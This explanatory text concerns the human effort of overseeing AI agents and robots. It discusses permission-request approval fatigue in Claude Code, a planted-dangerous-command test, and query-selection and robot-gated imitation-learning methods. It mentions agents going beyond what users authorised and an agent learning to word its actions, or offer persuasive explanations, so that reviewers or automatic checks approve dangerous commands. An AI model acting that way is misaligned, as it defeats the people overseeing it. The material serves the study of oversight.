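An agent's supervisor has to read the steps the agent took as well as the result. In *Memento No More* (2025), experts corrected agents by writing hints about recurring mistakes. Reading one failed run took about five minutes and writing the hint took two. A finished hint took 19 minutes, because the expert also had to write instructions for finding other cases of the mistake, then check and sometimes revise both the hint and the instructions. The expert spent about 14 of the 19 minutes reading and checking. Each hint covers a type of mistake, so 24 hints were enough for a set of office tasks, and they took 7.6 hours in total.

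Reviewing can also take up much of the time that the agent saves. Suppose a professional would need seven hours for a task, takes one hour to review an agent's attempt, and has to start again if the attempt is inadequate. If H is the time to do the task, v the time to review and q the chance that the attempt is good enough, the expected time is

v + (1 − q)H.

If q is one half, this is 4.5 hours, a saving of 36 percent. If q is below one seventh, reviewing takes more time than it saves.

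Recorded savings are smaller than in this example. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared experts working with and without AI on 220 GDPval tasks. Those using AI took about 23 percent less time on average, including time spent prompting, monitoring, waiting, reviewing and correcting. They may have used some of the saved time to improve the result. An AI system working alone matched the work of AI-assisted experts only about half as often as it matched the work of unassisted experts.

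### Approving an agent's steps

Permission requests divide the review of an agent's work into many small decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can request approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approved 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

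Each approval takes one click, but a developer may face dozens or hundreds of requests a day. If there are 100, glancing at each for five seconds takes about eight minutes, and reading each for 30 seconds takes 50 minutes. Every request also interrupts the developer's work. Unsurprisingly, people try to avoid them. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without a request, and 62 percent had either turned off the requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

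Experienced users of AI agents approve fewer individual steps and interrupt more, according to news reports on Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, an analysis of millions of interactions. The Decoder reports that new users automatically approve every action in about 20 percent of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40 percent by about the 750th session, while interruptions rise from 5 to 9 percent of turns.

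These users have moved from approving towards monitoring. The rise in interruptions could mean that they watch closely or, more simply, that they can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step, because they have turned off the approval requests. Constant watching would also take a lot of time, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic.

### When an approval is a habit

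A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97 percent of commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve about that many. Researchers can test for carelessness, as with monitoring a car, by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Anthropic commissioned such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automatic command checker blocked 89 percent of the same commands, so most of them were recognisably dangerous. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, a fall that resembles the vigilance decrement.

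The testers had less reason to be careful than developers do, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't damage their own projects. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most requests with the automatic check, which became the default for many subscribers in August 2026. But even developers four times as good as the testers would approve almost half of the dangerous commands.

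The same users are more critical of plans, rejecting 39 percent of those Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan describes the outcome in terms the user understands, and changing it early saves work later, whereas a permission request usually arrives in the middle of the task and concerns a technical command that is probably fine. The rejection rate shows that users read plans and are willing to refuse them, but not that they are good at spotting danger, since they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach.

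An approval is more likely to reflect judgment if the person had time to read the request, could understand its consequences and sometimes refuses similar ones. Approvals given within a second or two, or after a long run of harmless requests, are more likely to be habit. When a standing rule approves a request automatically, nobody has looked at it, so the approval reflects neither judgment nor habit.

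### Approvals as training data

Habitual approvals are poor training data because people give them to safe and dangerous commands alike. The testers approved 86.4 percent of dangerous commands. If they also approved 97 percent of safe ones, an approval would multiply the odds that a command is dangerous by 0.864/0.97 = 0.89, lowering them by only 11 percent. After 50 requests, an approval would lower them by only 2 percent. An approval from a reviewer who catches 95 percent of dangerous commands would lower them by 95 percent.

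If developers trained an agent to repeat whatever people approve, the tired reviewers' labels would reward dangerous commands 19 times as often as they penalised them. The agent might also learn to describe its actions in ways that win approval. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations before an automatic check of its commands, because a persuasive one could lead the check to allow something dangerous.

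Past approvals can also cause errors in the automatic check. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the check missed 17 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented, for example because the user had approved a similar action earlier.

Refusals and interruptions are better evidence because they require a deliberate act, but they don't always indicate danger. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and users refuse 3 percent of safe commands, perhaps because they want a different approach. If they detect dangerous commands at the same rate as the testers, only about 4 percent of refusals would concern a dangerous command. A short menu of reasons would let users indicate which refusals were about danger, and choosing a reason should take only a few seconds because they have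 already read the command.

Developers can also look for errors that users approved. Anthropic's 52 cases came from both actions that employees refused and actions that somebody flagged afterwards. The flagged actions matter most for training because they would have appeared as acceptable in a record of approvals.

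## Deciding which kind of help to request

A learner that can request several kinds of help needs a rule for choosing among them. The usual starting point is to request whatever is expected to provide the most information per unit of effort. If a request provides g bits on average and takes c units of effort, its score is g/c. A supervisor with ten minutes contributes the most information by answering the requests with the highest scores, if each answer is worth about as much as the last.

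Choosing a request well means considering both halves of the ratio, information and effort. The easiest request may be a poor use of time. Yes/no ratings, for example, are quick to give, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that robots need more of them. The most informative request is often for a demonstration, which can be tiring to give.

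### Calculating the expected information

The learner doesn't know the supervisor's reward function, so it keeps a set of M candidates. The information gain from a request Q is

gain(Q) = (1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | Q, w) · log₂ [ M · P(q | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(q | Q, w′) ],

where q is a possible answer and w is a candidate. The fraction compares the probability of the answer under one candidate with its average probability under all of them. If every candidate predicts an answer equally well, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the answer adds nothing. This is the same quantity as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the supervisor's own indecision, in a form that software can calculate.

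The probabilities come from the same choice formula as before, in which the supervisor usually, but not always, picks the better option. Here it also covers answers that accept or reject several behaviours at once:

P(answer | w) = Σ exp(β·R) over the accepted behaviours / Σ exp(β·R) over the accepted and rejected behaviours,

where R is a behaviour's reward under candidate w and β is the supervisor's reliability.

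Suppose a car could take any of four paths past the cones. The learner has four equally likely candidates, and under each a different path is worth one unit while the other three are worth nothing. With β = 3, a supervisor who demonstrates drives the best path 87 percent of the time, and the demonstration provides 1.24 bits. A comparison of two paths provides only 0.36 bits, because the supervisor answers correctly 95 percent of the time if one of the two is the best path but has to guess if neither is.

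These figures depend heavily on β, which may differ between kinds of input. If the same supervisor finds the car hard to control and demonstrates with a β of 1, the demonstration provides only 0.17 bits, less than half as much as the comparison. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports a user study in which learners chose significantly better requests when they used a separately estimated β for each kind of input instead of one default value. Estimating β takes extra work because people must first give feedback for a known goal, so that researchers can see how often they get it right.

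### How INQUIRE chooses a request

Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2023), in *INQUIRE*, put four kinds of request on this common scale. Each kind differs in what the robot shows and in what an answer accepts and rejects:

| Request | The robot shows | The answer accepts | The answer rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Nothing | The demonstrated motion | Every other motion |
| Correction | One motion | The supervisor's improved version | The motion shown |
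| Preference query | Two motions | The chosen motion | The other motion |
| Yes/no rating, if "yes" | One motion | The motion shown | Every other motion |
| Yes/no rating, if "no" | One motion | Every other motion | The motion shown |

The program then works through these steps:

1. It generates a sample of possible motions from the robot's current position by picking random actions.
2. It calculates how well each motion scores under each candidate reward function. All four kinds of request use the same scores, which keeps the calculation manageable.
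3. For each kind of request, it finds the version with the highest information gain, such as the most informative pair of motions to compare.
4. It divides the gain of each of these four by the logarithm of its cost, and makes the request with the highest result.
5. After the supervisor answers, it adjusts the candidates until they make all the answers so far as likely as possible. The average of the candidates is its current estimate of what the supervisor wants.

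Fitzgerald and colleagues assign effort values of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a preference query and 5 to a yes/no rating. They chose these numbers without measuring anyone's effort, and describe them as an example of how to take effort into account.

The program was tested on four simulated problems, including landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. When all requests were assumed to take the same effort, it began three of the problems by requesting a demonstration and then used almost only preference queries. The fourth problem didn't allow demonstrations, and the program requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 turns before switching to preference queries. When the requests were assigned different amounts of effort, it used a wider mix of them, including more ratings.

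On average, INQUIRE learned better than programs limited to one kind of request, and better than a fixed schedule of three demonstrations followed by preference queries. Its advantage was clearest when the robot had to make all 20 requests from the same position, where a second demonstration would be almost identical to the first. The fixed schedule chose its preference queries by volume removal, which can favour options people can't tell apart, so some of INQUIRE's advantage over it may come from asking better questions rather than from changing the kind of request.

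In all these tests, the supervisor was a program that always gave its best answer. People make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends on the kind of input. A slightly clumsy demonstration still carries most of its information, but pressing the wrong button on a yes/no rating gives the learner the opposite of what the person meant. INQUIRE couldn't allow for this difference because it used a β of 20 for every kind of request.

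### Dividing by cost or by its logarithm

Dividing by the logarithm of cost has a large effect on which request wins. Suppose a demonstration would provide 1.6 bits, a preference query 0.9 and a rating 0.35:

| Request | Gain | Cost | Gain ÷ cost | Gain ÷ log of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.6 bits | 20 | 0.08 | **0.53** |
| Preference query | 0.9 bits | 10 | **0.09** | 0.39 |
| Yes/no rating | 0.35 bits | 5 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

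Dividing by cost favours the preference query, but dividing by the logarithm of cost favours the demonstration by a wide margin, because the logarithm shrinks the differences between costs. A demonstration's assigned cost is four times that of a rating, but its logarithm is only 1.9 times as large, so the program penalises demonstrations much less than the assigned costs suggest.

The logarithm also makes the result depend on the unit of cost. If the designer used a unit five times as large, the costs would be 4, 2 and 1. The preference query would then win, with a score of 1.30 against 1.15 for the demonstration. The rating would have no score, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. With a unit ten times smaller than the original, the demonstration would win by even more. A designer could therefore change what the robot requests by switching from minutes to seconds, even though the supervisor's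 work would be the same. Dividing by the cost itself avoids this problem.

Fitzgerald and colleagues compared what INQUIRE and other programs had learned for a given total cost, without taking the logarithm of each cost. INQUIRE did best on average, so the logarithm didn't stop it from working well, but dividing by the cost itself would match that test more closely.

There can be a good reason to play down differences in effort, because every request interrupts the supervisor, who has to stop other work and understand the scene before answering. If this takes ten units of effort, the totals become 30, 20 and 15, and the scores become 0.053, 0.045 and 0.023, so the demonstration now ranks first. With these gains, any fixed effort above about three units puts it ahead of the preference query. A designer who believes that interruptions matter should measure this fixed effort and add it to each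 total, rather than use a logarithm, which adjusts for it by an arbitrary amount.

Supervisors may also ignore some kinds of request. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, give each kind a score that rises with the probability of a reply and falls with the effort required. The score includes a bonus for kinds that the robot has rarely tried, so that unlucky early results don't permanently rule one out. Suppose people agree to half of the requests for demonstrations and nine-tenths of the preference queries, and each request takes ten units of effort in interruption whether or not they agree. A preference query is then slightly better again, with an expected gain of 0.81 bits for 19 units of effort (0.043 per unit), compared with 0.8 bits for 20 units (0.040 per unit) for a demonstration.

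In four simulated tasks, their system learned to avoid harmful side effects, such as breaking a vase, at least as well as systems that always made the request requiring the least effort or the one most likely to get a reply. But it assumes that the designer already knows how much effort each kind of request requires from each supervisor and how likely that supervisor is to reply, and that every reply is immediate and correct.

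### How REALM chooses help during a task

INQUIRE chooses requests that improve a reward function, but a robot stuck halfway through a task needs help with its next few movements, whether or not it learns anything. *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025) chooses among no help, a discrete choice, a partial correction and remote control based on how spread out the robot's planned actions are.

The robot's policy can produce a different plausible plan each time it runs, so the software generates 50 plans for the next few movements. It measures their spread by differential entropy, a version of entropy for quantities that vary continuously, such as position. It then estimates how much spread would remain after each kind of help:

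- **No help:** All of the spread remains.
- **Discrete choice:** The software sorts the plans into two groups and averages the spread within each. Little remains if the plans form two tight bundles, such as one towards each of two bins.
- **Partial correction:** The person controls only the direction in which the plans differ most, such as the rotation of the gripper, and the robot controls the rest.
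- **Remote control:** Only the person's own small slips remain.

Each kind of help receives the value

V = λ · (h_max − h) / (h_max − h_min),

where h is the average uncertainty that would remain. The maximum, h_max, stands for a robot that might do anything within its range, and the minimum, h_min, for a person in full control. The fraction is therefore a certainty score from 0 to 1. The penalty factor λ is 1.0 for no help, 0.954 for a discrete choice, 0.885 for a correction and 0.862 for remote control. With invented certainty scores, the values for four situations are:

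| How the plans spread | No help | Choice | Correction | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | 0.90 × 1.0 = **0.90** | 0.93 × 0.954 = 0.89 | 0.96 × 0.885 = 0.85 | 1.0 × 0.862 = 0.86 |
| Into two bundles | 0.80 × 1.0 = 0.80 | 0.97 × 0.954 = **0.93** | 0.90 × 0.885 = 0.80 | 1.0 × 0.862 = 0.86 |
| In one direction | 0.80 × 1.0 = 0.80 | 0.86 × 0.954 = 0.82 | 0.99 × 0.885 = **0.88** | 1.0 × 0.862 = 0.86 |
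| In every direction | 0.70 × 1.0 = 0.70 | 0.78 × 0.954 = 0.74 | 0.85 × 0.885 = 0.75 | 1.0 × 0.862 = **0.86** |

At the roadworks, the system would request a discrete choice if some of its plans passed the cones on the left and others on the right. If all the plans went left but differed in how much room they gave the cones, it would request a correction.

Remote control always has a value of 0.862, because the method assumes that a person in full control resolves all the uncertainty. The penalties therefore work as thresholds. The robot acts alone only if its certainty is above 0.862. To beat remote control, a discrete choice has to raise certainty above about 0.90, and a correction has to raise it above about 0.97.

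Hagenow and Shah required only that help involving more input have a lower λ. They set the exact values by trial and error, in fewer than ten rounds, until the system was pleasant to use. The resulting penalties shrink differences in effort, as INQUIRE's logarithm does. They count a second of remote control as five times as much input as a second of correction, yet the two penalties differ by only 0.023.

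In a simulation where the right kind of help was known, the software identified it correctly 81 to 87 percent of the time, depending on the kind, and it recognised every discrete choice. Many of the errors occurred when one kind of uncertainty changed to another. When the robot needed no help, it requested help about 14 percent of the time.

### What the REALM study measured

Ten people then used the system with a real robot arm, which had to pick up a part, turn it to fit a slot and drop it into one of two bins. The robot had no camera, so only the person could see where the part was, how the slot was angled and which bin matched the part's colour. Coloured lights on the arm showed what kind of help the robot needed. For comparison, each person also used a system that requested remote control whenever the robot's plans varied too much.

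Everyone completed the task with both systems. With REALM they took significantly less time and gave significantly less input, which Hagenow and Shah calculated as

input = 0 × time without help + 1 × time correcting + 5 × time in remote control + number of choices.

The five stands for the five things a person controls remotely: three directions of movement, one rotation and the gripper. Time is measured in control steps, and the robot took seven or eight per second. One choice therefore counts as much as about an eighth of a second of correcting. That covers pressing the button but not looking at the part and deciding, so the formula probably overstates the effort REALM saved. The shorter total time shows, however, that the choices didn't cancel out the saving.

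NASA-TLX workload scores did not differ significantly. Hagenow and Shah had thought that switching among several kinds of help might make the work harder, and they take this result as a sign that it didn't. A study this small can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. If each person's two scores differ as much as in the earlier sample-size calculation, ten people are enough to reliably detect a gap of about 14 points, but not a smaller one.

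Seven of the ten people preferred REALM. A result at least this favourable would occur 17 percent of the time if people had no real preference. Those who preferred the other system liked having more control and only one mode to learn.

REALM also treats a wide spread of plans as a sign that the robot needs help. But the spread can also be wide because several plans are equally good, such as two safe ways round a box, and the person then answers a pointless request. The opposite error, when the robot's plans all lead to the same wrong bin, is more dangerous because the robot requests no help, and the version in the study gave people no way to take over on their own initiative.

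### Demonstrations before preference queries

If the supervisor will give both demonstrations and preferences, the demonstrations should usually come first. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives a proof that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse. The total information is

information from the demonstrations + information from the answers, given the demonstrations.

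The first term is the same no matter when the demonstrations take place, because the robot has no influence over what people demonstrate. Early demonstrations can only improve the second term, because the robot can then direct its questions at whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

Suppose a learner doesn't know which lane (left or right) or which speed (high or low) its supervisor prefers, and each unknown is worth one bit. The learner gets one demonstration, which will reveal the lane but not the speed, and one question. If the demonstration comes first, the learner uses its question to ask about speed and ends up with two bits. If the question comes first, the learner may ask about the lane, which the demonstration would have revealed anyway, and end up with only one bit.

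The proof depends on several assumptions:

- People don't adapt their demonstrations to what the robot still needs to know. If the robot could request a demonstration of a particular situation, a later one might be worth more than an early one.
- The learner's model of how people demonstrate is accurate.
- Choosing the best question at each turn also produces the best series of questions. This holds for a single question, but the paper acknowledges that there is no such guarantee for a series.

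In simulations of four tasks, putting one demonstration before 15 preference queries was consistently but only slightly better than putting it after them. Having the demonstration at all mattered much more. A learner with one demonstration and ten answers did as well as a learner with no demonstration and 30 answers in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft task and 20 in a robot-arm task. The first demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 answers. The same paper's user study exchanged four further demonstrations for 15 answers, a rate of only 3.75 answers per demonstration. The tasks and methods differed, but the gap suggests that demonstrations lose value quickly after the first.

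Extra demonstrations can even do harm. In the robot-arm task, learners that started with three demonstrations did worse than those that started with one. Good demonstrations were hard to give, and several poor ones made the learner confident in the wrong reward function. Starting with a single demonstration was reliable in every task tested.

Merker and colleagues reduce this harm by having the learner discard what flawed demonstrations implied about neglected aims. The learner also assumes a weight near zero for features unrelated to the task. Averaged over 20 simulated set-ups, these changes improved the learned behaviour's score by 13.0 percent after five preference queries and 11.3 percent after ten. However, if the learner wrongly marks a well-taught aim as neglected, it discards good information and has to use questions to recover it.

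Two programs that were free to choose the order of their requests mostly asked for demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. INQUIRE did so in every problem that allowed demonstrations, as long as all requests had the same cost, and *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* reports that demonstrations followed by comparisons was the best mixture in its tests. The best order is less clear for other kinds of input. Anand and Saisubramanian found that having people show single safe actions worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task but after corrections in the vase task. When INQUIRE's requests were assigned different costs, it sometimes began with a series of low-cost ratings. The proof doesn't settle such cases, because it compares two orders of the same inputs, not the value of a demonstration against its cost.

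### When to stop asking

As the learner becomes more certain, each answer provides less information, and eventually no request is worth the supervisor's effort. Bıyık and colleagues derived a stopping rule in which the learner subtracts a measure of the effort each question requires from the question's information gain, and stops when the result is negative for every question.

The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that earlier answers only reduce what later ones are expected to add. If no single question is currently worth the effort of answering it, then no list of questions fixed in advance is worth it either. But when the learner can choose its next question after seeing an answer, a poor question may lead to an unusually good one, so the rule can stop too early.

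To subtract effort from information, the designer has to decide how many bits would justify one unit of effort. For the three requests in the earlier example, different prices give different decisions:

| Price of one unit of effort | Demonstration | Preference query | Yes/no rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 bits | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | Demonstration |
| 0.08 bits | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.05 | Preference query |
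| 0.10 bits | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.15 | Stop |

When the supervisor's effort is given little weight, the most informative request is the best choice. As that weight increases, the last request still worth making is the preference query, which provides the most information per unit of effort, 0.09 bits. Subtracting weighted effort from the information gain therefore leads to the same choice as dividing the gain by effort when the supervisor's time is scarce, but not when it is plentiful.

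In simulations with 100 users on each of four tasks, the stopping rule ended the questions close to the best point, judged by the total information gained minus a penalty for how hard each question was to interpret. The penalty did not measure anyone's time, and the researchers tuned its level beforehand on other simulated users.

Bits of information don't all have the same value. A learner may be unsure whether its supervisor wants one metre of space beside the cones or 1.2 metres, though either would be acceptable. It may also be unsure whether the supervisor would ever allow it to drive on the pavement. An answer to either question could provide one bit, but only the second is likely to prevent an accident. A company can instead estimate how much an answer would reduce the expected cost of failures and compare that with the supervisor's pay. This takes more work than calculating bits,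 but the company doesn't have to invent a price per bit.

### Putting a price on watching

INQUIRE's costs apply only to answering requests, and REALM's input formula gives no weight to time without help. Yet people in the REALM study had to watch the arm and its lights throughout to avoid missing the next request. Someone also has to watch in case the robot makes a confident mistake.

Suppose a robot takes one minute over a task. With the first system, the supervisor watches for 40 seconds and controls the robot remotely for 20. With the second, the supervisor watches for 40 seconds, controls it remotely for eight, corrects it for ten and spends two seconds on a choice. If a second of remote control counts as five units and a second of correcting or choosing as one, the second system's saving depends on the price of watching:

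| Price of one second of watching | First system | Second system | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 52 | 48% |
| 1 | 140 | 92 | 34% |
| 5 | 300 | 252 | 16% |

The last row is plausible, since Vasta and Biondi found that supervising a partly automated car takes about as much mental work as driving it.

Ignoring the effort of watching also favours some kinds of help over others. When Anand and Saisubramanian limited their simulated robots to one kind of request, corrections prevented side effects with the fewest requests. But to give corrections in their system, a person has to follow the robot's actions and step in when one is unacceptable, and they note this reliance on constant human guidance as a drawback. Counting only the moments when the person steps in makes corrections seem to take much less effort than they do.

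When somebody has to watch anyway, watching takes the same effort whichever request the robot makes next. Like the fixed effort of handling an interruption, this is a reason to choose requests that provide more information each time.

### Replacing assigned costs with measured ones

*Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2019) criticised earlier work on varying the kind of feedback for ignoring the effort of obtaining it from people. When researchers assign effort values instead of measuring them, the values tend to follow the assumed ranking, in which demonstrating takes the most effort. INQUIRE assigns a demonstration twice the effort of a preference query, even for landing a spacecraft. In the spacecraft task that Koppol and colleagues gave to people, however, choosing took longer than demonstrating.

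The simplest replacement is the supervisor's total time per usable answer, including failed runs, resets and waiting. In the earlier household robot example, this came to about 179 seconds for a demonstration. If the robot's supervisors watched whole 83-second runs and needed two seconds to rate one or four seconds to choose between two, the gains from the earlier example would give:

| Request | Gain | Assigned cost | Estimated time | Bits per minute |
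|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.6 bits | 20 | 179 seconds | 0.54 |
| Preference query | 0.9 bits | 10 | 170 seconds | 0.32 |
| Yes/no rating | 0.35 bits | 5 | 85 seconds | 0.25 |

The demonstration now provides clearly more information per minute, because the preference query takes almost as long. If the interface instead drew both motions in one picture, and people could choose in five seconds, the preference query would provide 10.8 bits per minute. No single table of how long each kind of help takes can therefore apply to every robot, or even to two interfaces for the same robot.

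A designer can compare requests by the time they take and set a separate limit on strain, which time doesn't measure. In the mug task, for example, guiding the arm by hand was much more physically demanding than choosing. The robot could request whatever provides the most information per minute until the supervisor has spent, say, 30 minutes of a shift guiding the arm, and then switch to preference queries.

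The effort a request takes also differs between people and changes during a shift. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* recommends learning the mental burden of each kind of input for each user, though its own method ignored effort. The system can at least log how long each supervisor takes over each kind of request and use a recent average. It should check faster answers before treating the requests as easier, since a tired supervisor may be guessing. Mixing in a few questions with known answers would show whether β has fallen along with the response time.

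The gains from each kind of help also need checking. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained learners on six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments and found that the best kind varied. Descriptions of which situations are good or bad usually worked best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. They used similar numbers of examples of each kind, so the results show value per example, not per minute of effort. A pilot study can compare value per minute by spending an hour of supervisors' time on each kind of request and testing the learner after each.

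The pilot study only has to measure effort precisely enough to choose between the requests. With the assigned effort values, the preference query scores 0.09 and the demonstration 0.08, but the demonstration would score higher if it took 17 units of effort instead of 20. An error of that size is likely in any small study, but it does little harm because requests with nearly equal scores are nearly equally good. Measuring effort matters more when the assigned value could be several times too high or too low, as it can be for long videos, unfamiliar controls and time spent watching.

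## Deciding when to request help and who keeps watch

Either a person or software must detect when a learner needs help. In a human-gated scheme, the supervisor does this and so must watch the learner all the time. In a robot-gated scheme, software estimates when the learner is in trouble and requests help, so the supervisor can do other work in between. Robot-gating removes the constant watching but adds interruptions, some of them when the learner would have managed alone. The software also misses some failures, and then nobody is there to prevent them.

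### An hour under each scheme

Suppose a robot arm gets into trouble four times an hour, a takeover takes one unit of effort, and a minute of watching takes half a unit. A supervisor who watches for the whole hour spends 30 units on watching and four on takeovers, or 34 in total. Each takeover takes only one unit because the supervisor already knows what the arm is doing.

With robot-gating, the arm requests help ten times. Each request takes one unit of effort for the context switch from other work and one for the help itself, so the ten take 20 units. Three requests come when the arm is in trouble, and seven are false alarms. The arm gets into trouble a fourth time but fails without requesting help. Robot-gating is therefore better if that failure is less bad than spending another 34 − 20 = 14 units of effort. Picking up a dropped parcel probably takes less effort than 14 takeovers, whereas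 a car crash is far worse.

The result depends heavily on how much effort watching takes. Even if the failure added nothing, robot-gating would come out ahead only if watching took more than 0.27 units a minute. If the failure added five units, the threshold would be 0.35. A designer who assumes that watching takes no effort will therefore always choose human-gating, though measuring the effort might lead to a different choice.

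The calculation also assumes that the supervisor catches every failure, which the evidence on vigilance makes doubtful. If the supervisor also misses one failure in four, human-gating takes 33 units plus a failure and robot-gating takes 20 plus a failure, so robot-gating is better however serious a failure is.

Human-gating also lets a learner use an attentive supervisor's silence as training data, an advantage these totals leave out. Silence provides no information when nobody is watching, so a robot-gated learner has to learn from its requests alone.

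### False requests and missed failures

If the arm still requests help in three of the four cases of trouble, the number of false requests determines how expensive a failure can be before human-gating becomes the better choice:

| False requests per hour | All requests | Effort | Robot-gating wins if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 28 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| 7 | 10 | 20 | 14 |
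| 12 | 15 | 30 | 4 |
| 14 | 17 | 34 | 0 |

In the third row, robot-gating takes much less effort than watching, even though 70 percent of the requests are false. With 14 false requests an hour, it no longer takes less effort.

Designers can usually trade false requests against missed failures by changing the threshold at which the software requests help. Suppose a more sensitive setting would catch the fourth failure but add five false requests. The six extra requests would take 12 units, so the change is worthwhile if preventing the failure is worth more than 12. Choosing the setting this way is better than aiming for a particular share of false requests, because it accounts for how bad a failure is.

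### SafeDAgger and the cost of queries

Robot-gated methods have come to account for human effort one kind at a time. DAgger, in which the expert labels every state the learner reaches, did not account for the expert's work. Zhang and Cho (2016) objected in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that such constant work easily exhausts a human driver, and they measured effort by the number of times the learner consults the expert.

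SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. When the network predicts that it will, the expert drives, and the learner trains on the records of that driving. The second network makes its prediction from the learner's observations, without consulting the expert.

In a racing simulator, the threshold classed about a fifth of the initial examples as unsafe. Before any further training, the learner drove perfectly when the expert took over at the moments predicted to be unsafe, which was 7 percent of the time on empty roads and 11 percent in traffic. The expert's share of the driving fell over the following rounds, and after the third the learner drove perfectly by itself.

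The expert was a program that knew the positions of the other cars and could take over instantly, whereas people need 2.7 seconds on average to do so. In one further run, Zhang and Cho had the network predict disagreement a second in advance and saw a similar trend, but most drivers need more warning than that.

### LazyDAgger and the cost of interruptions

Counting queries treats 20 scattered actions the same as 20 in a row, although the scattered ones interrupt the supervisor far more. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, therefore added context switches to the cost:

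B = L·C + D,

where B is the supervisor's burden, C is the number of context switches, L is the time each takes and D is the number of actions the supervisor performs. Time is measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 switches, because control changes hands at both ends, and cost 20L + 20. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 4L + 20.

SafeDAgger uses the same threshold to give the supervisor control and to return it to the learner, so control switches often when the predicted disagreement hovers around that threshold. LazyDAgger reduces this switching by using a second, lower threshold for returning control to the learner. While the supervisor is in control, LazyDAgger also compares the supervisor's actual actions with the learner's instead of relying on a prediction.

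In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger reduced context switches by 79, 56 and 46 percent compared with SafeDAgger. But its takeovers were longer, so it lowered the total burden only if each switch took long enough. The break-even switch times were zero, 4.3 and 7.6 actions. Walking across a warehouse to reach the robot easily takes longer than this, but a switch may not if the person is already holding the controls.

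LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the supervisor's actions during training, to show the learner a wider range of situations. The supervisors in these simulations were programs, but a person might find the controls unreliable, as drivers do when they share control with DAgger.

Hoque and colleagues left the noise out when a person supervised a real robot that smoothed, aligned and folded a cloth. Over ten attempts with each method, SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions, and LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 actions. LazyDAgger therefore took less human effort if a switch takes more than about a quarter of the effort of an action. The robot succeeded eight times with LazyDAgger and twice with SafeDAgger, mostly because SafeDAgger ended the help too early. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't request help when it was about to do something quite different from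 what the supervisor would have done.

### ThriftyDAgger and a budget of requests

SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger both need a designer to tune the thresholds, and it is hard to predict how many requests a threshold will produce. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set how often the robot may ask for help, such as at 1 percent of time steps, and calculates the thresholds from the states the robot has already visited.

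ThriftyDAgger requests help for two reasons:

- **Novelty:** Five copies of the policy, each trained on a different sample of the data, propose different actions. This suggests that the robot has seen few similar situations.
- **Risk:** The robot has a low estimated chance of finishing the task from here, even if the situation is familiar.

Risk matters because some familiar steps leave little room for error. A feeding robot may still need help bringing a spoon close to a person's mouth, even after doing it many times. The size of the disagreement between the learner and the supervisor is a poor guide here, because a small difference near the mouth can be more dangerous than a large one in open space.

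In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and put it over a peg. With the budget for help requests set at 1 percent of steps, novelty triggered requests at 1.15 percent of steps and risk at 0.79 percent. The software applies the budget to each reason separately, so a designer who wants 1 percent in total should set it at about 0.5 percent.

After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot succeeded by itself in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 after training with HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to take over. ThriftyDAgger also needed fewer takeovers, averaging 0.88 per successful training episode compared with 1.49. But the takeovers were much longer, and the supervisor performed 44 actions per episode, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger.

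Whether this saves effort depends on how demanding watching is. If starting and ending a takeover together take as long as ten actions, the supervisor's work per episode is equivalent to about 52 actions with ThriftyDAgger and about 35 with HG-DAgger. But HG-DAgger's supervisor also watches the robot perform 97 actions, so ThriftyDAgger takes less effort overall if watching an action takes more than 0.18 of the effort of performing one.

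### People supervising three robots at once

Hoque and colleagues also tested the methods on ten people, each supervising three simulated robots that were doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, people played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. With HG-DAgger they watched all three robots and had no game. The averages were:

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Rings placed | Card pairs found |
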